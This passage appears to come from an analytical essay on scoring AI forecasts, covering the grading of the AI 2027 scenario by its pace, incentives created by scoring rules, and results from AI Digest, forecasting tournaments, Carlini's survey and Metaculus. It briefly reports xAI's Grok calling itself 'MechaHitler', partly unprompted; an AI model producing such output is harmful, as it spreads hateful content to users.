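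It is a mistake to stop at the cut-off for unreached milestones but use the whole curve for those that have happened. Suppose the cautious forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that a milestone will happen by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2027. The scorer checks at the end of 2026. If the milestone has happened, he can score both deadlines, because a milestone reached by the end of 2026 has also been reached by the end of 2027. If it hasn't, he can score only the first. Her probability for the end of 2027 therefore counts only when the answer is Yes, so she gets the best expected score by saying 100%. If he waits until the end of 2027 to score that deadline for every milestone, she has no reason to exaggerate.

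Neither score is reliable if progress on the milestone affects when the scorer stops looking. Evaluators sometimes abandon a test because models have become too good for it. Suppose models have a 50% chance of becoming able to beat a benchmark this year, but in half of those cases its maintainers see this coming and retire it first. If the judge counts a retired benchmark as unbeaten, only 25% of such forecasts will come true, and a forecaster will get the best score by saying 25%. Voiding the retired cases would leave one success for every two failures, so the best forecast would be 33%, still below the actual 50%. The criteria need to name a successor to the test, or a judge who can decide what would have happened if it had not been retired.

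### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives a single figure for most of its measurable predictions, such as a benchmark score by a certain month, with no probability distribution to score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded the predictions for 2025 by how fast progress was compared with the scenario. The resulting "pace of progress" multiplier is 1 if progress matches the scenario, 2 if it is twice as fast and 0.5 if it is half as fast.

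For SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project used 72% as the starting point, and the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The write-up doesn't print a formula, but the simplest reconstruction is to divide the actual gain by the predicted one:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19

If the scenario's path was a straight line, models in mid-2025 were at the level it predicted for about a fifth of the way through the period.

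The result depends heavily on which scores count. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, put Opus 4.1 at 80% in August and considered the same prediction "remarkably close". The higher figure may come from a set-up that allowed several attempts at each problem, and so may the 72% starting point. When the scenario came out, the best single-attempt scores on the benchmark's leaderboard were around 65%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 70.3% by making several attempts in parallel and using a trained scoring function to choose among them.

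| Starting score | Score in mid-2025 | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| 72% | 80% | 0.62 |
| 65% | 74.5% | 0.48 |

If models were allowed several attempts for the 72% score but not for the 74.5% score, the top row understates how much they improved. The two lower rows are probably more accurate, but they still show much slower progress than predicted.

METR's 80% time horizon was hard to score because it was unclear what the scenario had predicted. The graph that AI Futures Project originally shared contained an error. The horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, which reaches a "superhuman coder" in March 2027.

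The 1.04 is a fair score for the model if the graph misrepresented it. But the 0.66 is the better grade for what the group published, because readers in 2025 saw the graph, and a grader who can choose between two versions of a prediction after seeing the data can usually find one that fits. The predictions for the end of 2026 differ much more. The April 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, while a trajectory made by hand in the group's newer model predicts about a year. The group would do well to say beforehand which prediction it will use.

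### From fifteen predictions to one number

AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher partly because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, most of which was growing roughly on schedule.

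The group preferred the lower figure because it didn't want one topic to dominate, and it thinks the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing. That reason is sensible, and the choice made the scenario look worse, but announcing the weighting in April 2025 would have left no doubt about it. Averaging multipliers also skews the result upward. One prediction at half the expected pace and another at twice the expected pace average 1.25, although the two errors are equally large as ratios.

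The most troublesome category was uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI software research, which nobody can observe directly. In the comments under the grading, AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift when it wrote the scenario, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, its estimate had risen only to about the level it had assumed at the start.

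For example, suppose the group had believed that uplift was 1.2 and would reach 1.4, then decided that it had gone from 1.05 to 1.2. Using the original starting estimate, uplift did not rise, so the multiplier is 0. Using the corrected one, uplift rose by 0.15 against a predicted rise of 0.2, so the multiplier is 0.75. In its actual scoring, the group used the original estimate and got 17%, which it thinks was arguably too harsh. The low figure is appropriate for judging whether the scenario was right about the level of uplift, but it is little help in judging how fast uplift was growing.

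The multiplier also gives new dates for the rest of the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario came out 21 months before January 2027. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of this period to December 2027, and the same calculation moves its end to mid-2029. AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, and after allowing for that, it put the period at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

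Later in 2026, the group graded the scenario again and put the pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. At 75%, full automation of coding would come in mid-2027. Some of the increase reflects real events, such as OpenAI's valuation, which was well behind the scenario at the end of 2025 but had roughly caught up by spring. But the group also dropped some predictions from the grading: the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping a very low multiplier raises the average even if nothing else changes, while dropping predictions that were on pace may lower it. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much AI sped up. Grading the original fifteen predictions again alongside the new set would have separated the effect of real events from the effect of changing the predictions.

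AI Futures Project assessed predictions without numbers in words and judged most of them to be on pace. Some were hard to judge. The scenario said that by late 2025 AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user deliberately provoked them. Then xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had written and partly on its own. The group listed this as a potential counterexample without deciding whether it counted. Another prediction said that companies would "frequently" update their models, and a reader complained that this could mean anything from every few months to every day.

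### Why the pace is not a forecaster's score

The multiplier compares what happened with a single scenario, which its authors never claimed was their average expectation. Eli Lifland, one of those authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they had tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could while keeping it detailed. Its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. By publication, his median for artificial general intelligence had moved to 2028, although the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

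Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder. The trajectory that AI Futures Project used for its 1.04 figure reaches that milestone in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Mid-2030 is 62 months after publication, so if the pace were constant, Lifland's median would correspond to a multiplier of 23/62 = 0.37. A measured pace of 0.65 is therefore slower than the scenario's pace but faster than the one his median implies. It can't be used to grade Lifland's forecasting because it doesn't take into account any of the probabilities he gave.

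Grading forecasters by the multiplier, the actual rise divided by the predicted rise, would reward the wrong predictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best score on a benchmark has a 70% chance of rising by 5 points and a 30% chance of rising by 20. She must predict one number, and she gets a better grade the closer her multiplier is to 1. If she predicts 5 and the rise is 20, the multiplier is 4, which is 3 away from 1. If she predicts 20 and the rise is 5, the multiplier is 0.25, which is 0.75 away. Her expected distance from 1 is therefore 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 if she predicts 5, and 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.53 if she predicts 20. She does best by predicting 20, even though she thinks it is less likely, because a rise smaller than predicted can never put the multiplier more than 1 away from its target. If higher multipliers earned better grades instead, the forecaster could get as high a grade as she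 liked by predicting almost no progress.

AI Futures Project uses the multiplier to update its forecast. It writes down a detailed path, later checks how fast the world is moving along it, and then adjusts its forecast of what comes next. A single path is useful for this because readers can see which parts are ahead and which are behind. The method's weakness is that it assumes the pace so far will continue, while the scenario itself depends on AI research speeding up sharply once AI can automate coding.

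Scenario authors could make each figure easier to score by attaching a probability distribution to it. For SWE-bench, they could have written "85% by mid-2025, with an 80% chance that the best score is between 74% and 90%". The 85% alone missed the actual score of 74.5% by 10.5 points. With the range, that score would have been near the low end of what they expected, and a scorer could have compared their distribution with anyone else's.

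## What scored AI forecasts have shown

Some surveys have asked forecasters for ranges like this, and enough of their questions have resolved to compare the answers with what happened. The largest set of these questions for a single year comes from AI Digest's survey about the end of 2025, whose criteria caused many problems of interpretation.

### A year of benchmark scores and revenue

AI Digest recruited most of its 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The results therefore show how well a fairly young group that expects fast progress can forecast,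 and AI researchers in general may forecast differently.

For benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, each respondent gave a median and could add a range with an 80% chance of containing the answer. The forecasts below are the medians of those medians, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The starting values include OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open.

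| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
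| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On all five benchmarks, the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change. The difference was small only on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate than the respondents were.

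The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was accurate, but this is less impressive than it looks because it combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. The best score was 2% until OpenAI announced 24% for o3. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30% below the outcome, and those who answered afterwards had a median about 10% above it.

The o3 announcement also affected how individuals ranked. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 ranked forecasters, but 8th among the 138 who had answered before the announcement. The second ranking is fairer because it compares him with people who had the same information.

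On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies not to publish high scores, since a model that does well on cybersecurity tasks might attract unwelcome scrutiny. They were wrong about what companies would report, and this could have lowered their forecasts even if they judged the technology correctly. Others expected the tasks to be hard but didn't extrapolate from earlier scores.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. This was partly because the survey's starting figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the combined total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

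Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, had forecast about $17 billion. In a review of her answers for Planned Obsolescence, she says she had confused annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) with revenue for the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that this couldn't excuse the miss, because she must have got her number by multiplying the survey's annualised starting figure, so its close match with whole-year revenue was a coincidence. Her error did little to lower her rank, since the typical respondent had made almost the same one.

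### Three risk ratings

The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four categories. Three of these questions have an answer in Epoch AI's analysis, and all three are Yes. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. Their average Brier score is

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

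That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and so is the average log score, at −0.72 against −0.69.

Most of the penalty comes from the 30% forecast, on the question that the survey's organisers had earlier said would be ambiguous. Without that question, the Brier score would be 0.14, much better than chance. Even with all three questions included, the result is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because if the medians were correct and the questions independent, all three would resolve Yes about 12% of the time.

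The reasons people gave for the low forecast are more informative than the score. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of a High rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted the second, but GPT-5.2 seems to have done it. Forecasters who estimate the two routes separately are less likely to let the difficulty of one lower their estimates for both.

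### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

AI Futures Project calls it naive to read the benchmark results as putting the world roughly on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the respondents' median date. Respondents who expected it later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it by 2030. The two groups' mean scores were 0.059 and −0.014 respectively, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

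Epoch AI suggests why the two groups might do equally well. People can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take a long time, because they think benchmarks leave out much of what real work requires. RE-Bench, for instance, has clean tasks with quick feedback, while actual AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. If the two groups disagree about how much benchmarks leave out, scoring more benchmark forecasts won't settle it. Questions about revenue or the use of AI in research would be better tests.

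A larger study of a different group also found little connection between short-term accuracy and long-term views. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks about events over the next few years and about catastrophes by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports correlations close to zero between accuracy on the questions that had resolved and estimates of the long-run risks. A reader therefore can't yet use the short-term scores to choose between the risk estimates, though the estimates may not all be equally good.

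### The Olympiad and three benchmarks

The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes were about what AI could do: a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Both groups had considered all four unlikely.

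| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question was about the year an AI would win gold, but the probability of a win by 2025 can be scored like any yes-or-no forecast.

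| | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |

Both Brier scores are close to the worst possible. The log score separates the groups more clearly, since the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did. Their 8.6% was close to the 8% Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky a few months before the tournament.

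The averages of 9.7% and 24.6% include only outcomes that occurred, so they can't show whether a group was calibrated, and anyone can raise such an average by giving high probabilities to everything. Suppose a forecaster gives each of forty milestones a 10% chance and four of them happen. She is perfectly calibrated, but her average over those four is only 10%. Another forecaster who gave all forty a 90% chance would average 90% over the same four. Over all forty, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 and the second's is 0.73, where lower is better.

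It does show that the experts expected those particular outcomes more than the superforecasters did, since they gave all four higher probabilities. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The outcomes clearly weren't independent, since better language models helped with all of them. But however strongly they were linked, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

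These four outcomes are reasonable evidence that both groups underestimated AI, provided nobody chose them because they were surprising. The tournament had other AI questions, and a complete check would include those on which AI progressed more slowly than expected.

Across the 38 questions, however, the experts did no better than the superforecasters, because their advantage on AI disappeared on other subjects. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster technological progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

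The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend. Reported scores for AI forecasts should include an extended trend as a reference, because it is much harder to beat than a coin flip.

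### A forecast for 2030 that came true within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a forecast that proved wrong even sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 is therefore at least 33%, so the median forecast for that year was at least 19 points too low.

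One reader of the institute's post thought this overstated the progress. The hard set contained only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but only two that no model had solved before.

The reader's objection doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because the question was about the best score of a single model. It does make the result weaker evidence about ability. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 15 problems independently, it has a 16% chance of solving at least five. If five such models take the test, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them solves five or more.

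### Narrow ranges

A scorer can sometimes detect overconfidence before any question has resolved. Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the correct answer. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) looked at how the ranges overlapped.

One question was what percentage of the other participants in a programming contest the best AI system would beat. Each respondent gave a range and claimed to have only a 10% chance of being wrong, but no possible answer falls within more than half of the ranges. At least half of the respondents will therefore be wrong whatever happens. To illustrate, if three people give ranges of 10 to 30, 40 to 60 and 70 to 90, at most one of them can be right.

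Bad luck can't explain this. Well-calibrated forecasters may all miss the same question because something unexpected happened, but there should be other possible outcomes that would have made nearly all of them right. Carlini found no such outcome for this question, and he reports the same overconfidence throughout the survey. He can't tell from this method which individuals were overconfident, though, or whether people expected too much from AI or too little.

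AI Digest's respondents did much better. Across the seven questions in the first table, about 77% of their 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% they had claimed. For the five benchmarks alone, the share was 81%. Both figures may change slightly because Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome after its original analysis.

Several things could explain the difference. AI Digest's questions covered about one year, while Carlini's covered at least two. AI Digest also made ranges optional, and fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a valid one, so those who did may have been unusually careful about uncertainty. The 906 ranges also concern only seven outcomes. If AI companies had earned $20 billion instead of $30.4 billion, far more of the revenue ranges would probably have been right, even with the same forecasts.

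### Hits and misses without probabilities

The full record in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) covers 69 predictions graded since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses and 57% if each counts as half a hit.

Neither figure measures accuracy the way a Brier score does, because the predictions had no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent for predictions that most people gave a 10% chance, but terrible for ones that everyone considered nearly certain. It is also hard to compare 2025 with earlier years, because five of its predictions were scored as partial, compared with only eight of the previous 59.

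The grading has sometimes been generous. In 2021, the report predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the leading model's parameters. That meant 90.88% accuracy with about 244 million parameters. The prediction was graded a hit because a Google model with 475 million parameters "almost matched" the accuracy, at 89.53%, although strictly speaking that model missed both targets.

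Selection can also make public predictions collected by other people look worse. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025) evaluated claims about 2025 made from 2023 to 2025 and found that they mostly overestimated AI's capabilities. It warned that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make a notable prediction about it.

That warning helps explain why the errors differ in direction from one record to another. The experts and superforecasters recruited by the institute underestimated AI, while people who volunteered striking claims in public tended to overestimate it. AI Digest's respondents, who also volunteered but had to answer a fixed list of questions, were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Correcting a new forecast for past bias therefore requires a record from similar people on similar questions, because AI forecasters have no general bias to correct for.

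### Yes-or-no questions and ranges on Metaculus

An older review by Metaculus covered 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, with 10,497 forecasts, and 88 resolved questions about dates or levels, with 13,683 forecasts. Metaculus scored the community's median forecast and its own "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme. It averaged the scores over the time each question was open.

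| | Brier score, yes or no | CRPS, dates and levels |
|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Reference forecast | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The reference forecast is 50% for yes-or-no questions and an even spread over the whole range for the others. Metaculus published these figures to rebut a claim, based on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions, that its AI forecasts were "near chance". Someone who said 71% every time and was right 71% of the time would expect a Brier score of about 0.207.

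Metaculus concluded that its forecasters did better on ranges than on yes-or-no questions. Comparing each score with its reference supports this, since the community improved on the reference by 44% on ranges and 17% on yes-or-no questions. The raw scores alone don't support it, because a CRPS averages over every possible threshold, including easy ones far from the outcome. Even a forecast spread uniformly over the range scores 0.167 on average if outcomes are equally likely to fall anywhere in it.

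But the two sets had different questions, and the ones with ranges may have been easier. The review also included only resolved questions, which favours forecasters who predicted early dates.

Comparing the two Metaculus forecasts may tell us more about how a question's form affects accuracy. The Metaculus Prediction beat the community forecast on yes-or-no questions and did slightly worse on ranges. One of the review's authors told a reader that the community had already been overconfident on the worst range questions, and that making its forecast more extreme increased the problem. People's forecasts may therefore need more extreme probabilities on yes-or-no questions but wider distributions for dates and levels. Since the Metaculus Prediction also weights users differently, the comparison can't isolate the effect of making forecasts more extreme.

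### Little evidence about events against dates

These records offer almost no comparison between event-based and date-based predictions. AI Digest's questions had a fixed deadline, worded as "by December 31st 2025" in Metaculus' version of the survey, the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. Carlini used fixed years, and the State of AI Report grades its predictions after about twelve months. Stephen Casper's ten predictions are a rare scored example tied to a named paper. His Brier score of 0.022 is far better than any of the averages above, but it covers only one paper.

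The records are also not fully independent of one another. AI Digest, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus all asked about benchmark scores in the same few years, when the arrival of models trained to reason at length raised many scores together. Epoch AI notes that results on the survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they measure the same underlying ability. A forecaster would therefore have looked skilled or unskilled on most of them depending on a single judgement about whether reasoning models would arrive.

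No published study seems to have asked forecasters about the same AI milestones in both event-based and date-based form and then scored the answers. The closest experiments, by AI Impacts and by Zhang and colleagues, randomly varied whether people gave a probability or a year. Both versions are about calendar time, and the experiments compared the answers with each other, not with what happened.

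Researchers could directly test whether having to think about a deadline makes people worse at predicting the research itself. They would randomly divide forecasters into two groups. One group would predict whether lab L's next model will score above 80% on a benchmark when L releases it. The other would give the probability that L releases the model by 31 December, and the probability that the model passes 80% if it is released by then. With the log score, researchers could separate the second group's errors about timing from its errors about the model, and compare only its errors about the model with the first group's.

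Such a study would need many milestones. By MacKay's rule, if two sets of forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, detecting a difference of 0.01 in their average Brier scores could take about 400 independent questions. The tournament has so far resolved 38 questions across all subjects.
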